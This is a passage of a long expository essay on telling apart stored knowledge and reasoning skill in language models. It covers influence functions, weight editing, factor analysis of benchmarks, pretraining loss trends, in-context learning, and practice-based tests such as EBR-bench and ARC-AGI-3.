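influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

L is the model's loss on the document, and ∇L measures how that loss changes with each weight, which gives the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights. H is the curvature of the training loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their final values. A document can push the weights further in a direction where the loss barely rises. The function f is the log-probability of the model's answer, and ∇f measures how that log-probability changes with each weight. A positive result means that the document made the answer more likely.

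The best-known application to reasoning is a 2024 study by Ruis and colleagues of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They gave the models 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and simple equations. Calculating the influence of every training document would have taken too much computing, so for each question they ranked a sample of 5 million documents by influence, with 2.5 billion tokens in total.

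For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the 500 most influential documents. It did so for 55% of the questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even counting cases where the steps appeared in separate documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents ranked below the top 500, so the low figures weren't due to a lack of such documents in the sample.

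The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to show how to solve them. For the slope questions, they included a textbook exercise with the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) and JavaScript code that calculates the same thing. Documents like these appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap, and neither did control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

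This is good evidence that the models applied a stored method to new numbers. But it shows nothing about problems for which the training text contains no method, because the researchers chose kinds of problem that the models could already solve at least 80% of the time.

Another weakness is that a few rare documents outside the sample might contain the exact answers and have more influence than anything in it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for sums as simple as 7 − 4, and the overlap between slope questions supports their view. They also looked only at pretraining. Later stages of training for current models include a lot of mathematics practice, so the documents that influence their answers may be of a different kind.

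### Looking for the divide inside the network

Curvature can also be used to look for memorised text in a model's weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, observed that if a model has stored a passage word for word, a small change to its weights in the right direction will stop the model reciting it correctly. The loss on that passage is therefore sharply curved in that direction. Different memorised passages depend on different directions, so when the loss is averaged over a lot of text, each of these directions looks flat because very little of the text depends on it. A direction that many different texts depend on stays curved in the average.

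Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire concluded that removing the flattest directions should remove recitation and leave shared abilities intact. They first tested this on an image classifier, after giving random labels to 10% of its training pictures. The classifier could only learn those labels by memorising them, so the researchers knew exactly what it had memorised. After the edit, the share of random labels it reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%. The share of those pictures for which it gave the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

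They then edited three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. The original model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word, and the edited one only 3.4%. The effect on other tasks varied:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source supplied | 93–99% |
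| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The distinction between knowledge and skill would predict most of this order. Accuracy held up better on open-book questions than on closed-book ones, and best on reasoning. It also fell more on rare facts than on common ones. In one test, accuracy fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies, the rarest kind of fact tested, but hardly changed on the largest city of each country. This fits Feldman's argument that a program has to memorise rare cases individually.

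Surprisingly, performance fell more on mathematics than on factual recall. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The task is to find the total. Both the original and the edited model correctly worked out 80 and 160 and wrote 20 + 80 + 160. The original then gave the right answer, 260, but the edited model, which had kept the method but could no longer do the final addition, gave 220.

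Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised many small sums, or it may have a real procedure for adding that uses a few precise directions in the weights, which other tasks rarely need. Those directions would look just as flat in the average as the ones for a memorised passage. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so flatness seems to measure how specialised a mechanism is, and memory is only one kind of specialised mechanism.

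The percentages for reasoning may overstate how much skill the model kept on tasks with few possible answers, because a model that guesses on true-or-false questions is still right half the time. The edit may also hide memorised text without erasing it. Merullo and colleagues expect that such text could resurface after further training.

Editing the weights at least shows that a change inside the model causes a change in its answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, instead observed the internal activity of unmodified models. They scored 16 models on 24 benchmarks, which they sorted by whether each mostly requires recall or reasoning, and examined a few of the models more closely. They point out that their results are associations, because they didn't intervene in the models' processing.

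One of Wang and colleagues' checks shows how easily such associations can mislead, because the result depended largely on how each benchmark's questions happened to end. Earlier research had suggested that the lower and middle layers of a network often handle facts, while upper layers matter more for multi-step reasoning. The check measured what proportion of each layer's activity was close to zero while a model read a question, and the lower layers appeared to respond differently to different benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues added "Answer:" to the end of every question, the differences shrank and the order of the benchmarks changed considerably. Recall and reasoning benchmarks showed no statistically significant difference with or without the added ending.

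A second method gave a clearer contrast. Wang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct option from a model's internal activity before the model had written anything. They compared its accuracy with a baseline of always picking the most common answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe beat the baseline by 69 percentage points on SciQ, a set of science questions, but by only 11 points on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. With two other models, it did little better than the baseline on MathQA and on LogiQA, a test of logic. The contrast persisted when the researchers swapped the prompts for the two kinds of question.

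This would make sense if a model can retrieve a fact while reading the question but has to write out its working to solve a problem. However, the evidence is weaker than the SciQ result suggests. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe gained 22 points on BioMixQA, the other recall benchmark, only 4 more than on LogiQA, a reasoning benchmark. Wrong options in reasoning tests also tend to resemble the right one more closely, and that alone could make the right one harder for a probe to identify.

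Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models' behaviour matched the probe's results. They replaced the correct option with "none of the above", which then became the correct answer. Accuracy on SciQ fell sharply for all six models, whereas adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option made little difference. A model that firmly knew the answer should have noticed that it was missing. So even on SciQ, where the probe worked best, the models relied partly on seeing the right answer in the list.

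A division inside a network may therefore not match the one a tester cares about. The sheep problem would ordinarily count as a test of skill, but the edit could not separate the parts of OLMo-2 that solved it from those used for memory. Conversely, if a model can either recall an answer or work it out, disabling one route may leave its score unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model had not been using that route.

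## Patterns across the scores of many models

Researchers can also look for knowledge and skill by comparing the scores of many models on many tests, which doesn't require access to the models' training text or weights. If two tests draw on the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Knowledge tests and reasoning tests should therefore form two clusters, with higher correlations within each cluster than between them. Psychologists developed factor analysis to find such clusters in people's test scores.

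### A small factor analysis

Suppose a developer trains models in three sizes. At each size, one version gets extra encyclopaedia articles and the other gets extra puzzles. Their invented scores are:

| Model | Capitals | Dates | Logic | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, extra articles | 36 | 34 | 24 | 26 |
| Small, extra puzzles | 24 | 26 | 36 | 34 |
| Medium, extra articles | 56 | 54 | 44 | 46 |
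| Medium, extra puzzles | 44 | 46 | 56 | 54 |
| Large, extra articles | 76 | 74 | 64 | 66 |
| Large, extra puzzles | 64 | 66 | 76 | 74 |

The two knowledge tests, capitals and dates, correlate at 0.99, and so do logic and algebra. But capitals and logic also correlate at 0.76. Factor analysis tries to explain all these correlations with a few hidden quantities, called factors:

score ≈ test average + (loading₁ × factor₁) + (loading₂ × factor₂) + remainder

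Each model has a value for each factor. A test's loading on a factor is how strongly the test depends on that factor. In a closely related method, principal component analysis, the first factor is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, and the second captures as much as possible of what remains. Here the first factor accounts for 91% of the variation, and all four tests load on it about equally. The second accounts for the other 9% and contrasts the knowledge tests with the reasoning tests.

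The first factor is just size, which raises every score, so the 91% alone doesn't show that the models have a single general ability. Similarly, taller children in a primary school tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. If we subtract the average score for each size, the correlation between capitals and logic changes from 0.76 to −1, because within each size the model with the higher capitals score has the lower logic score.

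The effect of size is harder to subtract with real models. Many developers keep the number of weights secret, and larger models often have more training text and better post-training. Practice at exam formats, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in newer models, can also raise scores on both knowledge and reasoning tests.

### One factor or several

Studies of real models have found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, plus a narrower one that combined subject knowledge with reading and writing. Larger models tended to score higher on both. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that one component accounted for about 80% of the variation across standard benchmarks.

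Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that the factors change whenever new models are added to the analysis, and cite the different results of the first two studies as an example. Removing the small and medium models from the invented table would also change its factors. The only remaining difference would be between extra articles and extra puzzles, so the contrast between knowledge and reasoning would become the first factor.

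Some researchers combine many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by fitting both to the observed scores. The index can therefore compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. The best score among non-reasoning models has risen by 6 points a year.

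One pair of models on the index suggests where the difference comes from. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model released in December 2024, scores 133.1, and DeepSeek-R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. DeepSeek made both from the same base model, so the 6.6-point gain cannot come from more facts learned in pretraining. R1's additional training probably made it better at solving problems, but it may also have taught it methods common in benchmark questions. The index can't separate these two effects because it gives each model only one score.

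### Rating what each question demands

Zhou and colleagues rated what each question demands instead of inferring abilities from correlations. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding text. Five cover knowledge of natural sciences, applied sciences, formal sciences (such as mathematics), social sciences and humanities, and everyday life. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

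GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample, discussed their differences and agreed on a level for each question. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale.

The researchers then estimated each model's ability on each scale from its own answers. For each scale, they used only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one being measured, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate as the level rose. The ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. For example, Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, based on about 3,800 questions. Adding other models to the study would not change this figure, whereas it could change a score from a factor analysis.

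Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can suggest why the model fails. In the researchers' example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4, even though its other three abilities are sufficient.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from three families. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, on picking out relevant information, and on inferring what other people think or want, although only about 300 questions tested this last ability. Some of these gains appeared even in small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. One such model, with 32 billion weights, made up for weaker knowledge with better reasoning and answered 74.8% of all questions correctly. Llama-3.1-405B,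 which has more than ten times as many weights, answered 68.3% correctly.

ADeLe also shows that many benchmarks mix knowledge and skill. A set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of ADeLe's other scales. A model that gets a question wrong may therefore lack a fact rather than the ability to reason.

To test whether the ratings could predict results, the researchers trained a program for each model that used a question's 19 ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly. They scored each program by how often it gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.50. The programs averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of their training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A language model fine-tuned on the text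 of the questions scored 0.84, 0.79 and 0.69 on the same three tests.

These predictions are useful, especially for new tasks, but they don't prove that the scales separate knowledge from skill. The program could do well just by detecting which questions are hard, whatever the reason. It was also worse at predicting how reasoning models would do on new benchmarks, where its accuracy for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute such falls mainly to a shortage of varied and very difficult questions.

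More basically, each ability estimate still mixes several demands. A question rated 4 for knowledge may also be rated 4 for reasoning, so a model that reasons badly can get a low score for knowledge. The ratings also describe what a question should require, but a model might have memorised the answer. The scale for unusual questions is meant to detect this, but GPT-4o has to rate them without access to other models' training data.

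### Size against training text

If knowledge depends on size more than reasoning does, the two should respond differently when a developer changes a model's size or its training text. The computing needed for pretraining is roughly:

computing ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who doubles the number of weights has to halve the amount of training text. Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with different balances between the two. The best balance for answering factual questions had more weights, while the best balance for writing code had more text. Changing the mix of training text shifted the best balance, but the difference between the two kinds of task remained.

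This is better evidence than correlations across commercial models, because the researchers controlled size and data. It also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that knowledge depends on size, and the idea that isolated facts take up room in the weights. But code is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning, since a programmer also needs to know a language's commands and libraries.

### What a fall in loss contains

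Pretraining loss is another single number that improves as models get better. To calculate it, a tester shows a base model some text, and records the probability it gives to each actual next token:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of "I really like chocolate", where one of the probabilities is the chance the model gives to "chocolate" after "I really like". Researchers also call this average log-perplexity. A loss of 0.91 means that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 40%, because e^(−0.91) ≈ 0.40. (This is a geometric average.)

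A model can lower its loss by learning facts, but also by learning spelling, a programmer's habits or a method of calculation. Suppose its average loss per token on a 100-token passage falls by 0.02, for a total fall of 2. This could come from a single token whose probability rose from 10% to 74%, perhaps because the model learned one fact. It could also come from every token becoming 2% more likely, for example because the model got slightly better at imitating the writer's style.

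A model's loss also depends on the text used to measure it. A model trained on more computer code will usually have a lower loss on code, even if it is no better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, therefore used benchmarks instead of loss to compare models trained on public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tested, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Their benchmarks were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice, so the gain from better data may partly reflect better preparation for such questions.

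The way a model divides text into tokens can also distort comparisons. Two models that each have a total loss of 20 on a passage predict it equally well overall, but if one divides it into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0.

### Loss on newly published text

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, avoid the token problem by measuring loss per byte of the original text. A model that predicts a text well could be used to compress it, since likely tokens need fewer bits. Their measure, the compression rate, starts from the bits per byte that Luo and colleagues used to test historical models. It divides that figure by the eight bits in an uncompressed byte and is written as a percentage. At a rate of 10%, the compressed text would take up a tenth of its original space, not counting the model.

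The researchers tested how well 80 base models compressed text published in July 2026, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. The text comprised 500 samples in each of 14 categories, including news, fiction, encyclopaedia articles, scientific papers and code. Larger models generally compressed the text better, and models that compressed it better also tended to score higher on MMLU. But model size could explain this association, as in the invented table.

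New text makes recitation less likely but doesn't remove the advantage of stored knowledge. A news report from July 2026 may name a president who has been in office for years, and a model that learned the name in training will predict it more easily.

Comparing how well models compress encyclopaedia articles, as a proxy for knowledge, and mathematics papers, as a proxy for reasoning, did little to separate knowledge from skill in one family of models. From the Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights to the one with 9 billion, the compression rate fell from 10.23% to 8.02% on English encyclopaedia articles and from 7.81% to 6.06% on mathematics papers, a reduction of about 22% in each case. Larger models may gain knowledge and skill together, but mathematics papers also contain many names, definitions and stock phrases that a model can predict without reasoning.

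Comparisons between families are more informative. Gemma-4-31B compressed news more than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did (to 7.46%, compared with 8.25%) but compressed mathematics papers slightly less (to 5.98%, compared with 5.78%). A single average would hide this difference, though it may reflect each developer's choice of training text more than how well the models reason.

### The acceleration in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and that other techniques mainly harness it, and therefore proposes loss as a common measure for comparing developers' models. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later, unnamed model. By the same conversion as before,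 the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis by the research organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. All the losses were measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

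The size of this acceleration is less certain than the figure suggests, because the second line covers less than a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI acknowledges the sample of code is small. He adds that the losses may not be corrected for GPT-4o's change in how OpenAI's models divide text. If the newer method uses fewer tokens for the same code, it would raise the average loss and hide some of the earlier progress, making the first line too flat and the acceleration too large. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the graph is an artefact, but thinks it possible.

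Even if the measurements are right, the acceleration may come from a backlog of improvements rather than faster research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary improvements arrived together with a large increase in computing. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the default explanation unless a better one is found. A chart of loss against computing, which Raschka would like to see, would help to test it. If the recent models fell on the same curve as the older ones, extra computing would be enough to explain the acceleration.

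Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) includes a curve showing that loss has fallen over time for Anthropic's models, as it has for OpenAI's. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

### More knowledge or more skill

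OpenAI's earlier models show that loss can barely change while capability scores rise considerably. Mowshowitz observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-5.2 scores 153.3. Most of the 27-point gain must have come from something that barely affects how well a model predicts OpenAI's code, and Mowshowitz attributes it to post-training and the move to reasoning models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of Pachocki's article, reports that, according to OpenAI, a chain of thought does not reduce a model's perplexity.

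This fits Raschka's view that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. But pretraining also teaches methods, as the influential documents in Ruis and colleagues' study suggest, so the large fall in loss during 2026 could reflect better problem-solving as well as more facts. The earlier gain may not be all skill either, because loss on code is a poor guide to how much a model knows about medicine, and post-training can itself add facts and well-practised methods.

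A tester could learn more by measuring the loss on particular words. In the sentence "The half-life of caesium-137 is about 30 years, so after 90 years one eighth remains," a model needs a stored fact to predict "30" but can work out "one eighth" from the rest of the sentence. A fall in loss on "30" would suggest more knowledge, and a fall on "one eighth" more skill. The tester would need many such sentences with varied numbers, because a model may have memorised a common example. Replacing the real substances with invented ones, as Gu and colleagues did with people and places, would make it less likely that the model had memorised the answer.

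Tan and colleagues' results already allow a rougher comparison between predictions near the start of a document and those further on. At 1 to 2 kilobytes into scientific papers, RWKV7-G1J-7.2B compressed better than Qwen3-8B by 0.07 percentage points. At 16 to 32 kilobytes, it did worse by 0.37 points, although both models had improved. RWKV7 processes text in sequence and carries forward a summary of limited size, while Qwen3 can refer back to earlier passages directly. The change in ranking therefore probably reflects how well each model uses what it has just read. A single average would combine this skill with the knowledge each model stored in training.

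## Learning from the prompt, from practice and from search

A model that uses what it has just read well can succeed at a task its training never covered. The text may come from the prompt, from notes the model made on earlier attempts, or from a web search. In each case the weights stay the same, so any improvement during the test must come from the new information and the model's skill at using it. It is hard to tell whether the model learned something from the information or only used it to recall what it had already stored.

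### Recognising a task or learning it

Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a review with no label. A model that has read thousands of reviews needs the examples only to identify the task, and can then label the last review using what it already knows. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call this task recognition in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. Task learning, by contrast, means learning a link between inputs and labels that the model did not see in pretraining.

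They separated the two by scrambling the labels. In one version of the prompt, they chose each example's label at random, so "The movie is great" might be labelled "negative". The examples still reveal what kind of task it is, but not which reviews deserve which label. A model that gets more answers right than chance would predict must therefore be recognising the task. If a model relies on recognition alone, then:

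P(answer | new review, labelled reviews) = P(answer | new review, reviews and labels listed separately)

In other words, shuffling the labels among the examples would make no difference to its answer.

In another version, Pan and colleagues kept the labels accurate but replaced the label words with symbols such as 0 and 1, and removed any description of the task. They changed which symbol stood for which label in every prompt, because even a digit can have associations (0 tends to suggest "negative"). A model cannot know in advance that 1 stands for a bad review, so it has to learn this from the examples.

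The researchers tested models from three families, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights, on 16 sets of classification questions. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat regardless of model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 percentage points with eight examples. With symbols, small models mostly did worse than with random labels, but large ones improved steeply with more examples. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to match their scores with ordinary, correct labels.

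The large models learned very little from the examples, though. With two labels there are only two possible codes, so the examples have to supply just one bit, namely which symbol means "positive". With three labels there are six codes, or about 2.6 bits. The ability to tell praise from complaint still came from training. Pan and colleagues also accept that a model might be matching the new pattern to a concept it stored in pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. Talkie turned an encoder into a decoder by changing one symbol, which was a similarly short step from its examples.

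The two abilities may also interfere with each other. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that they compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. When the researchers combined two small models, the pair outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights.

### A language from a grammar book

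Tanzer and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, gave models a much larger learning task: translating Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They gave the models a linguist's grammar, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate new ones. They scored the results with chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated about as well as that person.

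In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) separated the book's explanations of grammar from its example sentences to test which helped a model learn to translate. Almost all of the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. Grammatical information did help with narrower tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

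A translator can do well by matching words and phrases in a new sentence with those in the examples, so a good score doesn't show that a model can apply a rule it has just read. Ryle's bad chess player similarly had trouble applying maxims. A model's failure to use the explanations also doesn't prove that it can't use rules in general, since a reference grammar is written for linguists and might not suit a learner. But testing each part of a document separately is a good way to find out what a model has used, and few tests of supplied documents do this.

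Later tests, such as those by Gu, Tighidet and their colleagues, used invented facts instead of an obscure subject, and models did fairly well when given the right documents. Most questions in these tests require a model to find and combine facts. Learning an activity such as translation or a complicated game also requires the model to make many decisions that the document doesn't specify.

### Practice at an obscure board game

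People usually learn a game by playing it, and a tester can let a model do the same. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) introduced a test of this kind, EBR-bench. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch chose the game because models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it is played almost entirely with cards, so weak vision should not hold models back. The test covers only the game's five-day opening, which has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours.

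Each model got the rulebook, a card database and a map. It played the game's opening 10 or 30 times, depending on the settings, and could keep notes. Epoch told the models that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and finished far below the 20 objectives that one expert player reached. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they played better from the start.

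The models' play suggests why. In Earthborne Rangers, damage ("fatigue") removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round and gets 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 and got about 7.7, and they didn't learn to lose fewer. They also experimented little. Players build a deck before they start, and the best deck may yield twice as many objectives as the worst. Epoch counted 32 broad types of deck, yet each model used its favourite type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and in some cases in all of them.

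Epoch also gave the models a strategy guide containing an experienced player's advice. It raised scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, which Epoch considered modest for what was nearly an answer key. A later note on the report says that a more detailed guide, with a recommended deck and explicit steps, raised scores by more, so part of the original shortfall came from the guide. The two guides also test rather different things, because general advice leaves the model to work out how it applies to the cards on the table, whereas a list of steps mostly requires the model to follow instructions.

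The finding that models don't improve with practice is now out of date. Epoch's current account of the test, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, describes a change in how it measures learning. A model normally plays eight practice games and then two that count. In a separate run, the same model plays only two games and has to score as high as it can immediately. The learning score compares the two runs:

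learning score = best of two games after practice − best of two games without practice

This design is well suited to separating knowledge from learning. Both runs use the same weights and differ only in the amount of practice, so anything the model read about the game in training should raise both scores and largely cancel out when they are compared. A high leaderboard score, by contrast, could come from stored knowledge, good play on first meeting the game, or practice.

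At the time of an outside audit in July, models' learning scores were no better than zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Since then, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 have become the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, according to Ou in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. Models went from no measurable learning to gains close to people's in about five months.

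The human comparison comes from an experiment Epoch ran in July and August 2026. Epoch recruited 15 people through the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, and gave them a text version of the game with nearly the same information the models had. Two dropped out early. Participants could earn a bonus labelled "better than AI" for scoring at least 10 objectives, which shows roughly where models stood at the time. The best human score so far is a perfect 21. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have averaged above the median person and have occasionally matched the top person.

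Epoch could not have people play two games as if no practice would follow and then start afresh, so it measured each person's improvement by subtracting their score in the first two games from their score in the last two. People knew that their early games didn't count, so they may have held back in them, which would make their later improvement look larger. Epoch saw no sign of this in the records of play, but if they did hold back, the true human gain is smaller and the models are closer to it than they appear. A sample of 13 people also gives only a rough idea of how fast people in general would learn.

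Taking the best of two games introduces another small distortion. If a player's scores follow a bell curve, the better of two games will exceed the mean by about 0.56 standard deviations on average. A player who averages 10 objectives with a standard deviation of 1 will have an expected best of 10.6. If practice leaves the average at 10 but raises the standard deviation to 4, the expected best rises to 12.3, giving a learning score of 1.7 without any improvement in average play. This is unlikely to explain a gain of five objectives, but it could account for much of a gain of two.

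### A card that won the game

GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to classify. In an October 2026 update, Epoch AI reported that Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Earlier models had used the card without finding its full potential, though the best human player had found the same trick. Epoch then banned the card because it lets a player bypass much of the planning the game is supposed to test.

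The ban is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well a model learns the whole game, since one discovery can earn a model a high score even if it plays badly otherwise. But noticing that one card breaks the game is also a kind of learning, and an employer might be pleased with a worker who found such a shortcut. Banning the card makes EBR-bench a better test of broad skill, but the score no longer credits the model for finding the shortcut. The ban made no significant difference to the scores of several leading models other than Astra.

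How a model keeps its notes also greatly affects its score. Ten playthroughs produce far more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. When Epoch moved the compaction point from about 90% of each model's maximum to 250,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's fell by 11.9. Those changes amount to nearly three objectives, about as much as most of the gains from practice that Epoch had measured by October.

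The July audit, by the company Generality Labs, found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes instead of strategy. It recommended making models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure. Both positions make sense, but they lead to different scores. Forced reorganisation would bring the test closer to measuring what a model can learn under good conditions. In the current test, a model that understands the game but keeps poor notes looks the same as one that never understood it.

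The strategy guide helps distinguish the two. If a model plays well with someone else's notes and badly with its own, it is weak at working out or recording the lessons. If it plays badly with both, it cannot turn written advice into good moves. Learning during use also complicates safety testing, because a model could acquire abilities it did not have when its developer tested it.

### Keeping what a model has worked out

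The same model can get very different scores depending on how much of its earlier reasoning it can see. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzle benchmark, puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. It counts the actions a model takes as well as the levels it completes, because a model that stumbles on a solution after many attempts has learned less efficiently than one that works it out quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%. But the programmer Willison points out that Astra used OpenAI's own harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With the benchmark's default harness, Astra scored 62.7% and the run cost $26,000, compared with $19,000 with OpenAI's harness.

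OpenAI's harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction for long conversations, so the model can build on what it has already worked out. Neither feature gives the model facts about the games. The 37-point difference therefore shows how much a learning score can depend on memory during the test, even with the same weights and puzzles. The higher score is more useful to a developer who wants to know what Astra can do at its best, and the lower one is more useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

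ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model has grasped how an environment works, it generally needs about as many actions as a person does. ARC Prize had expected such models to need far more exploration than people, even in environments they eventually solved. When a model hasn't grasped how an environment works, more actions may not help much. An average score doesn't show this difference, because a model that masters six environments out of ten can have the same average as one that half-learns all of them.

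Practice can also make a model better at a test without making it much better at the activity. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), each model has one hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft against programs written by people. The best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. The models may have learned from practice, but more capable models may also both practise more and write better programs. The seven opponents also count towards the final score, so a model could do well by tuning its program to beat them in particular. Holding back an opponent until the end would help to show whether the programs had improved only against opponents they had practised against. Even GPT-6 Astra's program won only 7% of its games against the three strongest opponents.

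StarCraft also has a large literature on strategy, so a model starts its hour of practice with a lot of stored knowledge. EBR-bench avoids most of this problem by using an obscure game. But StarSkirmish requires the model to turn what it learns into a working program, so vague notes are not enough.

### The same questions with and without search

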